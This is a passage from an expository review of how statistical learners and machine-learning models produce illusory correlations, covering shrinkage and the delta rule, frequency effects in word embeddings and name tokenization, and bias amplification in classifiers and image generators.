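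The rule gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points, which is much smaller than the ten-point gap on one measure from the 1976 experiment, where participants put the share of good acts at 66% for A and 56% for B. A stronger starting belief widens the predicted gap to 3.3 points at most. That happens when the starting belief of one half counts as 18 extra acts instead of two, and a still stronger belief narrows the gap again by pulling both estimates towards one half. Costello and Watts suggest that people also forget many of the acts, which leaves them with smaller samples. When they simulated forgetting 80% of the acts at random, the estimates were 64% and 60%. They fairly point out that averaging across participants can exaggerate this sort of effect, and that nobody designed the existing experiments to test their rule.

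The argument also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Costello and Watts say that the rule applies to estimates about a wider population, not to questions about the sample. But two of Hamilton and Gifford's three tasks, the recall test and the frequency estimates, were about the sample. Those questions have correct answers, and uncertainty about a wider population doesn't justify wrong ones. The rule can justify only the trait ratings, and only as first impressions. Costello and Watts add that a rational person who knows about the effect should find more examples of the smaller group.

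### The reply

Bott, Kellen and Klauer (2021) replied in the same journal, *Psychological Review*. They dispute that the rule is uniquely rational and doubt that it describes what people do. Bott's thesis includes a version of the article that explains both objections in detail.

The rule of succession gives the *average* of the possible rates, which is the best estimate for someone who wants to keep the squared error small. Someone who cares only about being exactly right should choose the most plausible rate. With a uniform prior, that is the observed share, 69% for both groups, and the false association disappears. Other reasonable choices of prior and penalty for error can reverse the association. So a learner can follow probability theory with or without forming the illusory correlation.

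The more serious objection is that the rule doesn't describe people's judgments well. Like any form of shrinkage towards one half, it can't produce the estimates that crossed the midpoint. It also fails to predict people's preferences when the totals and the combinations conflict. For the table in which B had eight good outcomes and no bad ones, the rule gives 17/26 = 65% for A and 9/10 = 90% for B, which correctly ranks B higher, but people preferred A.

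Bott and her co-authors propose a different Bayesian calculation, in which people use only the totals. In 1976 the totals were 26 acts by A and 13 by B, 27 of them good and 12 bad. Someone who knew only these totals could not tell how many of the bad acts were B's, since it could be any number from 0 to 12. If it is four, the two groups have the same proportion of bad acts. Four of the thirteen possibilities are better for B than that, and eight are worse. If all thirteen are equally likely and we again use a uniform prior, the average estimates are 75% good for A and 53% for B. Associating the more common group with the more common kind of act is therefore a reasonable guess for a person who has lost track of which group did which acts.

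This model can produce estimates on the wrong side of one half, because B's acts are mostly bad in six of the thirteen cases. It also predicts that people who give A a higher estimate will give B a lower one, since an act that belongs to one group can't belong to the other. Bott and her co-authors found this negative relation in existing data. The rule of succession treats the groups separately, so it predicts no relation.

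With these assumptions, though, the gap in the 1976 data would be 22 points, about twice the ten points participants showed. A stronger prior belief that the groups are alike shrinks the gap, but the strength of that belief was adjusted to fit each study, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be with a fixed value. I can't confidently say from these numbers which explanation is right, but participants' gap lies between the 1.2 points expected from a person who remembers every combination and the 22 expected from a person who remembers none.

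### A learner that corrects its errors

No Bayesian reasoning is needed to get the same pattern. Consider a program that stores one number for each group, its current opinion of that group, starting at 0. A good act counts as +1 and a bad act as −1. After each act, the program moves its opinion a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.1 × (outcome − old opinion).

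This is the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1. It is the simplest form of gradient descent, with one weight per group and squared error as the loss.

The average outcome in the 1976 data is (18 − 8)/26 = 0.385 for A and (9 − 4)/13 = 0.385 for B, so a fully trained program should have the same opinion of both. On average, each update moves the opinion a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.385, so the expected opinion after n acts is 0.385 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The table shows how the program's opinions change as it is trained on more acts in the same proportions.

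| Acts seen (A, B) | Expected opinion of A | Expected opinion of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 14, 7 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 26, 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 52, 26 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 78, 39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The program prefers A at the point where Hamilton and Gifford stopped. If bad acts are more common than good ones, every opinion changes sign and the program prefers B. These preferences are averages over many runs. In any one run, the latest few acts move the opinion by more than the average gap between A and B, so a single program could easily end up preferring B.

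The gap starts near zero, grows and then closes, as Murphy and colleagues found in people. The program starts with no information about either group, learns about A sooner, and later catches up on B. This pattern is the best argument for treating at least some illusory correlations as unfinished learning.

Incomplete learning does not explain every case. Weigl points out that theories of incomplete learning predict that the effect will disappear with long training, while theories based on distinctiveness or loss of information predict that it will last. In Weigl's experiment, it was still present after 1,500 trials. By then, the delta rule would long since have eliminated the difference, and the rule of succession would have reduced it to less than a tenth of a percentage point. People who judged by the totals would still have seen an association.

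### Which learners could make these mistakes

The distinctiveness theory depends most heavily on human psychology. It requires a learner that remembers rare combinations better and judges frequency by how easily examples come to mind. A classifier trained by gradient descent also changes more in response to surprising examples, but under the delta rule these larger changes bring its estimate to the correct average. McGarty's explanation also requires something like a person, who wonders why the experimenter has divided people into two groups and looks for an answer.

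Attention theory is less specific to humans. Kruschke wrote it as a formal network model, so a computer can run it. But a program will show this bias only if it learns about one group first and then shifts its attention to whatever separates the second group from the first. Pseudocontingencies could arise in any system that receives the totals for each group and each outcome but not how often they occur together. A program that receives the group and outcome together in every example doesn't have to infer how they pair up, unless it fails to store the pairing.

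Shrinkage and unfinished learning require much less. The learner needs a starting value and fewer examples of one group than of the other, and it has to stop before the examples outweigh the starting value. Many machine-learning systems meet all of these conditions. Even then, shrinkage creates a false association in these data only when the starting value is wrong for both groups. If the program above began with an opinion of 0.385 for both groups instead of 0, its expected opinions would stay equal. Likewise, a statistician who shrinks each group's estimate towards the overall share of good acts, 27 out of 39, gets 69% for both groups however few examples there are.

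## Can how often a group is mentioned change what a model associates with it?

A program that learns from text has fewer examples of a group that writers seldom mention. Shrinkage or unfinished learning could then produce a false association even if writers described every group alike. Word embeddings are convenient for testing for this effect because a desktop computer can retrain them on altered text within hours.

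### Two measures of a word's gender

The usual measure treats each embedding as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Valentini and colleagues use this cosine as the similarity in their gender score, so a word x scores

mean of cos(x, f) over the female words f − mean of cos(x, m) over the male words m.

In 2018, Garg and colleagues found that scores of this kind, calculated for occupations from historical texts, tracked the share of women working in those occupations.

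The alternative measure uses raw counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If F stands for any of the female words, then

PMI(x, F) = log( P(x, F) / (P(x) P(F)) ),

where P(x, F) is the probability of finding x within ten words of a female word. Subtracting the same quantity for the male words, M, cancels P(x) and leaves

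PMI(x, F) − PMI(x, M) = log( P(x given F) / P(x given M) ).

This formula corrects for how common the gendered words are. In Wikipedia, the eight female words appear 8.4 million times in total and the eight male words 24.8 million times. A word that occurs 84 times near female words and 248 times near male words has the same rate for both, ten per million, so its score is log 1, or zero.

### Wikipedia with its words shuffled

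Valentini and colleagues trained two types of embedding on English Wikipedia. Skip-gram learns to tell a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random, while GloVe fits its vectors to a table of how often words occur near each other. They scored each of the about 222,000 words with at least 100 occurrences for how male or female its associations were. With both methods, the most common words tended to have male scores, and with GloVe the rare words tended to have female ones. The count-based scores were slightly male at every frequency, with no clear trend.

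Wikipedia's text could explain this result, if common words really do appear more often around men. To test this, the researchers trained new embeddings on their five shuffled copies of Wikipedia, where "he" is still more than three times as common as "she" but no word systematically appears more often near one than the other.

Common words still had male embedding scores. With both methods, the scores became more male as frequency increased, and they were large relative to their spread for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words again had female scores on average with GloVe, and slightly male ones with skip-gram. The count-based measure again showed a small male skew and no clear trend. So training on text without gender associations produced vectors that the standard formula scores as gendered, in the same direction for thousands of words.

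### How frequency gets into the vectors

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause by training word vectors on shuffled text and comparing random pairs. Pairs of common words had very similar vectors, while pairs that included a rare word were usually less alike. In shuffled text, every word's neighbours are a random sample of the whole vocabulary, so training moves all the vectors in much the same direction. Common words are updated so often that the random variation in their neighbours averages out, but rare words get few updates, so their vectors keep a large random part.

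A simplified model shows how this could create a gender score. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length r, where r is smaller for more common words. In the 300 dimensions that these embeddings have, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so for two words x and y

cos(x, y) ≈ 1 / √((1 + r²ₓ)(1 + r²ᵧ)).

Let r be 0.2 for the male words and 0.4 for the rarer female ones. A common word with r = 0.2 scores −0.051, and a rare word with r = 3 scores −0.016. Both words score as male, the common one more strongly, as with skip-gram on shuffled text. The calculation doesn't use the words' meanings. GloVe's results need a further explanation, because GloVe also places words of similar frequency near each other. This draws rare words towards the rarer gendered words, which are mostly female.

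The frequency pattern became clearer as skip-gram training went on. By the last pass through the text, frequency accounted for more of the variation among the vectors than anything else. The pattern also appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings the researchers tried.

They then changed the frequency of a single word in ordinary, unshuffled text. By deleting random sentences that contained "he", they reduced its occurrences from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion leaves the mix of words around "he" the same on average, but the scores changed greatly. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" moved towards the male side. Changing the frequency of "European" relative to "African", or of "poor" relative to "rich", had similar effects. A filter that removes documents from a training set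 could also shift such scores, even if it left every group's portrayal unchanged.

### Is the fault only in the measure?

Valentini and colleagues conclude that the measure causes the dependence on frequency. That is the right diagnosis for researchers who use embeddings to study what people write, and the error can be serious. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to measure how much closer Black names were than white names to unpleasant words. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' implicit racial bias, as measured by an association test, but the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets.

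Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare words tend to end up near negative words in an embedding. Tweets from areas with few Black residents seldom mention Black names, which raises the score regardless of the tweets' content. Areas with higher anti-Black scores had *less* racial resentment in surveys, which was one warning sign. Frequency may not account for everything, though. The relation with residential segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, and a non-significant result in 214 areas doesn't rule out a remaining relation.

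But the learner did produce the distorted vectors, and whether the distortion matters depends on what a system does with them. A next-word prediction model that had learned shuffled Wikipedia perfectly would give "nurse" the same probability after "she" as after "he", so its association would be zero, whatever the angles between its vectors. The distortion can affect a search program that ranks documents by cosine similarity, because those angles determine the ranking.

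In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested programs of the second type. They put different first names on 554 real résumés, used three embedding models to compare them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% with the highest cosine similarity. In the first test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large body of web text, in line with the two groups' shares of the population. In the second test, they chose white names that were as rare as the Black names.

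| | White names significantly preferred | Black names significantly preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White names 5.5 times as common | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% of tests |
| Equally common names | 22.2% of tests | 51.9% of tests |

A real system can therefore be sensitive to frequency, or to something closely tied to it. The experiment can't separate the two, because the researchers had to use different names for the common and rare groups. The common white names included John and Hope, while the rarer ones included Wilbert and Aileen, which may suggest a different age or class. The models had also learned from ordinary text, which contains real associations. Still, the reversal makes it hard to read the first result as a simple measure of what the models had learned about race.

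### Names in pieces

Frequency also affects whether a language model receives a name whole or in parts. These models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is often built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, so common names end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which may be split into "Emi" and "lee".

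*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) examined 3,757 American first names in four language models that are now obsolete. In BERT, a Google model, 62% of white men's names were single tokens, compared with 8% of Black women's. BERT tended to place rarer non-white names closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. However, this correlation vanished with a shorter list of words, and in the other three models it ranged from −0.14 to 0.23. Among women's names in BERT, common names had a stronger link than rare ones with family rather than career. That would make sense if the training text contains the stereotype, since more mentions give a model more chances to learn it.

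Wolfe and Caliskan also argued that models overfit rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared. Wolfe (2022) acknowledged in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that part of the evidence came from a programming error. The erratum does not overturn the finding that a model's representation of a rare name varies less between sentences than that of a common name.

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of splitting a name into several tokens from the effect of its demographic associations. They gave models multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, varying only the name, and recorded how often the models chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent", for each of 686 names. They then tried to predict a name's group from its pattern of errors, which would work about half the time if the model treated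 all names alike. With BERT, the predictions were almost always right in most comparisons, both between racial groups whose names had the same number of tokens and between whole and split names from the same group. This shows that BERT treated the groups differently, but not which names fared worse. Further training on examples in which every type of name appeared equally often barely reduced the difference, which suggests that it came from pretraining.

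Rare names usually differ from common ones in many ways, so these studies could not show that splitting a name has an effect of its own. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) better isolates the effect by comparing strings that barely made it into a vocabulary with strings that barely missed it. Small English-language models assigned significantly higher probability to a string when it was a single token, and the gap grew during training. Splitting is the likely cause, because the cut-off is close to arbitrary for such strings.

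Another possible cause is weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Like other forms of shrinkage, it has the most effect when there are few examples. Pinto and Galanti (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found that stronger weight decay made models with up to 3 billion weights worse at predicting rare tokens. The average error hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the problem.

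Unequal splitting is still common. Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter rolls against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Among the more common names, 65% of those associated with white men were single tokens in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12% of those associated with Black women. After adjustment for a name's length and frequency, the odds of being a single token were still only 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for names associated with white people. But voter rolls don't show how often a name appears in print, and names shared with famous people could account for some of the remaining gap.

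Nayeem and Rafiei then matched names kept as a single token with names split into several, pairing them by race, gender, length and frequency, and tested three recent models. They measured the probability of adjectives that fitted the task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant, at an intermediate stage of the calculation. On average it was two to three percentage points higher for single-token names. The fitting adjectives for a medical patient included "worried" and "ill", so the effect isn't just that common names are linked to more favourable words. By the final stage the gap had reversed for hiring and for medical concern, so a higher probability at the intermediate stage need not lead to a better decision. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each name appeared in these models' training data, so the names may not have been truly matched on frequency, and the difference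 in tokens may not be the cause.

### How frequency affects recent models

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the public training data of the OLMo models, which contain 7.4 trillion tokens. The models were then asked which of two items was more popular. The larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.795 with the counts and 0.755 with Wikipedia page views. Among the least-mentioned items, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.10. The models' popularity judgments thus closely follow how often items appear in their training data. But frequent mention is reasonable evidence of popularity, so this is not a false association, and it is little evidence of whether models also judge frequently mentioned items more favourably.

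Some evidence for this effect comes from reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can fine-tune a language model towards the better ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that when a prompt asked for the best thing, all ten reward models studied gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers allowed for common words being more positive. The paper compares this with people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. Seven of the ten models also scored common words higher when the prompt asked for the *worst* thing. Reward models therefore seem to favour common words whatever the question, which could help a frequently mentioned group when the question is flattering and harm it when the question is insulting.

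Evidence from models' choices between people's names is mixed. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two names better fitted a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. All five favoured names that were more popular among American babies, and the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. But all five also favoured women's names, whereas a simple preference for frequent names would have favoured men's, which were more common in the training texts that Wolfe and Caliskan examined. The order of the names had the largest effect, with odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1 in favour of whichever came first.

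A controlled experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to establishing cause and effect. The researchers trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences about invented pairings of people and institutions. They varied how often each person appeared with each institution, but kept the number of sentences per person the same. When exposure was equal, the models had almost no preference between the people. As exposure became more unequal, they came to favour the person they had seen more often with the institution. This preference was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama. However, the models were learning an association that was present in the data. Isolating the effect of frequency would require varying the total number of mentions while keeping the pairings in proportion, as Valentini, Sosa and colleagues did when they deleted sentences containing "he".

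## When do trained models exaggerate the associations in their data?

Real training data usually contain associations, and models sometimes strengthen these rather than just copying them, which is called bias amplification. A developer therefore can't rely on counting examples in the data to predict a model's bias.

In the best-known example, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84% of those the program labelled as cooking in new photographs from the same collection. Men made up 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training photographs, but 12% in the program's labels. Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7 points for activities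 that were already more than 70% male or female, though fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. In a second task, naming objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average rise was about 4 points.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao and colleagues measured each gender's share of an activity or object. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure can mislead when one gender is more common overall. In the COCO dataset, ovens appear in a larger share of the pictures of women than of the pictures of men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men still appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, and by this measure ovens are linked to men. The trained model strengthened the link between ovens and women, which by this measure was a reduction in bias.

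The measure also doesn't distinguish errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or wrongly predicted "man" in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it missed keyboards in pictures of men, but predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present. A developer could remove the gender error by not having the model predict gender.

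Their own measure therefore has two versions, one for each direction. To find out whether a person's group distorts the predicted label, take each group a and label t and calculate

Δ = P(model predicts t given a) − P(t given a).

Then set y to 1 if a and t occur together in the data more often than they would by chance, and to 0 otherwise. The amplification is the average, over all groups and labels, of

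yΔ − (1 − y)Δ.

Wang and Russakovsky imagine a collection of 80 photographs in which women are painting more often than men are. The classifier's predictions below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Painting in the data | Painting according to the classifier | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 women | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) | +0.15 |
| 40 men | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) | −0.10 |

Painting is associated with women in these data, so y is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the amplification is (0.15 + 0.10)/2 = 0.125. The association rises from 50 to 75 percentage points, and with two groups and one label, the measure is half that rise.

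This measure can't detect an association that exists only in the model's predictions. Suppose half of each group is painting, and a classifier predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The classifier has created a 20-point gap, but y is 0 for both groups, so the changes of +0.10 and −0.10 cancel and the measured amplification is zero. *DPA* (2024) proposes a measure that keeps the two directions but compares how well a separate program can predict the label from the group, first in the data and then in the model's predictions. That comparison should also reveal associations that the model created.

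A model with an amplification score of zero can still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. Yet at realistic thresholds, COMPAS wrongly classed people in one racial group as high-risk much more often than people in the other.

### Turning probabilities into decisions

The simplest cause of amplification is converting a probability into a yes-or-no answer. Suppose it rains on three days out of four, and a forecaster with no other information must say "rain" or "dry" each day. The forecaster will be right most often by always saying "rain", even though one day in four is dry.

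Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how strong this effect is when there is some further evidence. They considered two classes, with the more common one making up a share p of the examples. The evidence follows a bell curve within each class, and D is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A small D means weak evidence. The most accurate possible classifier then predicts the common class more often than it occurs, by

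B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If p is 3/4 and D is 1/2, β is about −2.2 and B is about 0.24. The classifier predicts the common class 99% of the time, although only 75% of the examples belong to it. It is right 75.1% of the time, compared with 75% for always predicting the common class. Moving the threshold so that it predicts the common class 75% of the time would reduce its accuracy to about 69%. This kind of amplification is therefore unavoidable when the goal is to maximize accuracy. Stronger evidence reduces it, and when D is 2, the classifier predicts the common class 79% of the time.

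Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern in four public data sets. The largest skew was in data on drug use, the set with the weakest evidence. In that set, 78% of people belonged to the common class, and the classifier predicted that class 12 percentage points more often than it occurred.

The formula concerns classes, but it also explains how associations between groups and labels grow. Suppose three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men in a dataset are painting. A program that can easily tell women from men, but has only weak evidence (D = 1/2) about whether they are painting, will be most accurate by labeling 99% of the women and 1% of the men as painting, which widens the gap between the groups from 50 percentage points to 98.

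If three-quarters of both groups are painting, the same program predicts painting for 99% of each, and the association stays at zero. This holds only if the evidence is equally good for both groups. If D is 2 for women and 1/2 for men, the most accurate decisions are "painting" for 79% of the women and 99% of the men. Unbiased data then produce a false association of 20 points, which more examples won't remove. The false association disappears when the two labels are equally common, because B is then zero whatever D is.

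Adjusting a threshold can therefore greatly change the measured amplification. Wang and Russakovsky reexamined the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. The model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. When they reset the threshold so that the two shares matched, the average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The original remedy, which adjusted the predictions for the whole set to keep them close to the training ratios, had reduced it only to 2.1. At least in the object-naming task, most of the amplification came from the choice of threshold. A program that reports probabilities instead of decisions can avoid the problem if its probabilities are accurate and nobody later turns them into decisions.

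### Too much weight on weak clues

That calculation used the best possible classifier. A classifier trained on limited data can have a skew that the best one lacks. Leino and colleagues studied logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They simulated data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong clue pointing to it, but all the weak, noisy clues pointed to class 1.

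After training by gradient descent on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, the classifiers gave the weak clues too much weight and predicted class 1 too often. These results are averages over 100 training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The skew grew with the number of weak clues and appeared only when those clues were noisy enough. With more examples, the weights fell towards their correct values and the skew faded.

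This skew can be reduced without losing accuracy, unlike one that comes from making the most accurate decisions. Leino and colleagues developed a way to find and remove overweighted clues. Their method eliminated 95% of the skew in a network that predicted whether people would call a celebrity's face attractive.

The simulated labels were perfectly balanced, so the skew came from the learner. But the simulation had no groups, and the skew would become a false association only if it affected one group more than another, for instance because the weak clues were noisier for that group. The skew fades as examples accumulate, so it fits the milder amendment to the mirror view, in which a learner adds bias only when data are scarce.

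### Shortcuts that a model does not need

Models can use the background of a picture to identify an animal even when the animal's shape is enough, and weak evidence can't explain this. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why it happens. In the paper's main example, most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. A model that relies on the background will call some camels on grass "cows", so its predictions link grass with cows more strongly than the training pictures do.

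They deliberately studied easy tasks, in which a simple rule based on the proper feature (the shape) always gives the right answer. They found two reasons why a classifier would still use the background.

One cause is geometric. If gradient descent runs for long enough, a linear classifier tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. In the image sets that Nagarajan and colleagues tested, separating more pictures by shape alone required larger weights, perhaps because larger sets contain more hard cases. A classifier that also uses the background can keep its weights smaller, because the background separates the many typical pictures and shape is needed only for the few exceptions, such as cows on sand.

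Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify all the pictures by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and the margin is 1, the weight w that the classifier gives to the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the exceptions are so few that r is 1/16, w is at least 0.5. As exceptions become as common as typical pictures, r approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero.

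The other reason is statistical, and it applies even when the geometry doesn't favor using the background. The first steps of gradient descent increase the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of pictures whose background matches the label. When the labels are equally common, 2p − 1 equals the association in the data, which is 0.8 if 90% of the backgrounds match and zero if half do. Later steps correct the mistake, but very slowly, because pictures that the model already classifies well hardly affect the weights. The background's influence relative to the shape's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

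Nagarajan and colleagues tested the statistical effect separately. They made two copies of a set of images and added a marker to each image. The marker matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then repeated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry, but neural networks trained on this unbalanced set relied on the marker more than networks trained on equal numbers of each copy. This happened with both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

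Two papers from 2026 describe the early stages of training in more detail. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used a common mathematical approximation of a neural network. They proved that it learns a spurious feature faster than the proper one at first if

s(2α − 1) > c,

where s and c are the strengths of the spurious and the proper feature, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If 95% match, the spurious feature needs to be only slightly stronger than the proper one, by a factor of 1.1. If 60% match, it has to be five times as strong, and if half match, no strength is enough. When the condition holds, the network's average answer for the exceptions is wrong early in training.

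LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network without that approximation. The correct label depended on whether two of the inputs differed, and a third input nearly always matched the label. The network learned to use the third input first, and exponentially fast. By then it was classifying most examples correctly, and its progress on the proper rule stalled. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't, even when there is enough data to learn the rule if the third input were uninformative.

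The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. Their result also shows that an amplification score can be a poor measure of harm. If 1% of the examples are exceptions, a network that gets all of them wrong raises the association only from 98 to 100 points.

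The limits derived by Nagarajan and colleagues and the condition from Fazla and Hashemi both imply that a shortcut has no pull if it isn't associated with the label. In these simplified settings, gradient descent exaggerates associations in the data but doesn't create new ones.

### Controlled experiments with images

Photographs from the web are poor tests of this conclusion because it is hard to know which associations they contain. Leino and colleagues recount a 2017 finding about ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Its basketball pictures included Black and white people in nearly equal numbers, but 78% of the pictures that a model labelled "basketball" had Black people in them and only 44% had white people. The data may still have been biased, because an equal split among basketball pictures doesn't mean that pictures of the two groups were equally likely to show basketball. If Black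 people appeared less often than white people in the rest of the collection, a picture of a Black person was more likely to show basketball, and the model exaggerated an association that was already there.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating the groups themselves. They took standard sets of small images and randomly labeled half of the object types positive and the other half negative. They then inverted the pixel values of positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and of negative images with probability 1/2 + ε. Inverted and normal images were the two groups, and the association between group and label was 2ε.

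Networks amplified the association at the values of ε between 0 and 1/2. The amplification generally increased with ε until ε was close to its maximum of 1/2. When ε was 1/2, the group completely determined the label, so there was nothing left to amplify. With harder images, the networks slightly weakened the association at this value, probably because they sometimes failed to recognise that an image was inverted.

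Hall and colleagues found no amplification when ε was 0, but this doesn't prove that networks don't invent associations, because they used the measure from Wang and Russakovsky. When the groups' rates are exactly equal, that measure is zero here whatever the network predicts. When the rates differ slightly by chance, its sign depends on which group happens to have the higher rate, so an invented association would tend to average out over the 20 runs. The theoretical results are better evidence on whether networks invent associations.

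Hall and colleagues found that as a network's capacity increased, amplification first fell and then rose, whether they varied the number of layers, the width of the layers or the strength of weight decay. They suggest that a very small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a very large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. The weight decay that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary.

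Amplification fell as the number of training images grew beyond a certain point. It was also lower with very few images, perhaps because the networks then failed to learn the association at all. During training, amplification was strongest early on, when the networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the association but were mostly wrong about the rest. It then declined before rising slightly near the end.

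The early peak seems to depend on which feature is easier to recognise. Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that networks had to detect inversion and the type of object defined the group. These networks *weakened* the association early in training. In another experiment, they blended two pictures into one image, with one picture determining the label and the other the group, and varied how visible each picture was. Networks weakened the association when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly dominant.

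If this carries over to photographs of people, amplification should be worst when a person's group is obvious and the quality being judged is subtle. Many uses that people worry about are like this, such as judging job applicants from video. But the experiments used only two groups, two labels and small images, and a person's gender or race is harder to detect than whether a picture is inverted.

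*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification in terms of error rather than association. It compares the gap in a shared model's error between two groups with the gap between the errors of two separate models, each trained on one group. Amplification occurs when the shared model's gap is wider. A model could make more errors about one group without linking that group to any label, so a wider gap doesn't imply a stronger association.

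Their theory covers ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights towards zero, and a simplified neural network. It predicts that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious feature. In most of the cases they examined, models with more parameters than examples widened the gap and smaller models narrowed it. After brief training, the shared model had about the same gap as the separate models, whereas Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early on. Hall and colleagues' result concerns associations rather than errors, so the two findings don't conflict.

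Sharing one model between groups can also help. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on red and green digits after mislabelling 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green. Accuracy differed less between the colours with a shared network than with a separate network for each colour, because the shared network could apply what it had learned from the cleaner red examples to the green ones.

### Do image generators exaggerate?

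An image generator doesn't have to choose a single answer. If a quarter of the engineers in its training pictures are women, it could make a quarter of the engineers it draws women. Amplification would therefore be harder to explain in generators than in classifiers.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training pictures and captions are public. They had it generate pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the share of women with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. In this initial comparison, the generated pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even split between women and men than the training pictures were. For engineers, the share of women fell from 25% in the training pictures to 10% in the generated ones.

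But the prompts didn't resemble the captions. Nearly 60% of the captions stated a person's gender, while the prompts never did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Among the engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest, which is the share that the model produced. The more closely Seshadri and colleagues matched captions and prompts, the less amplification they found:

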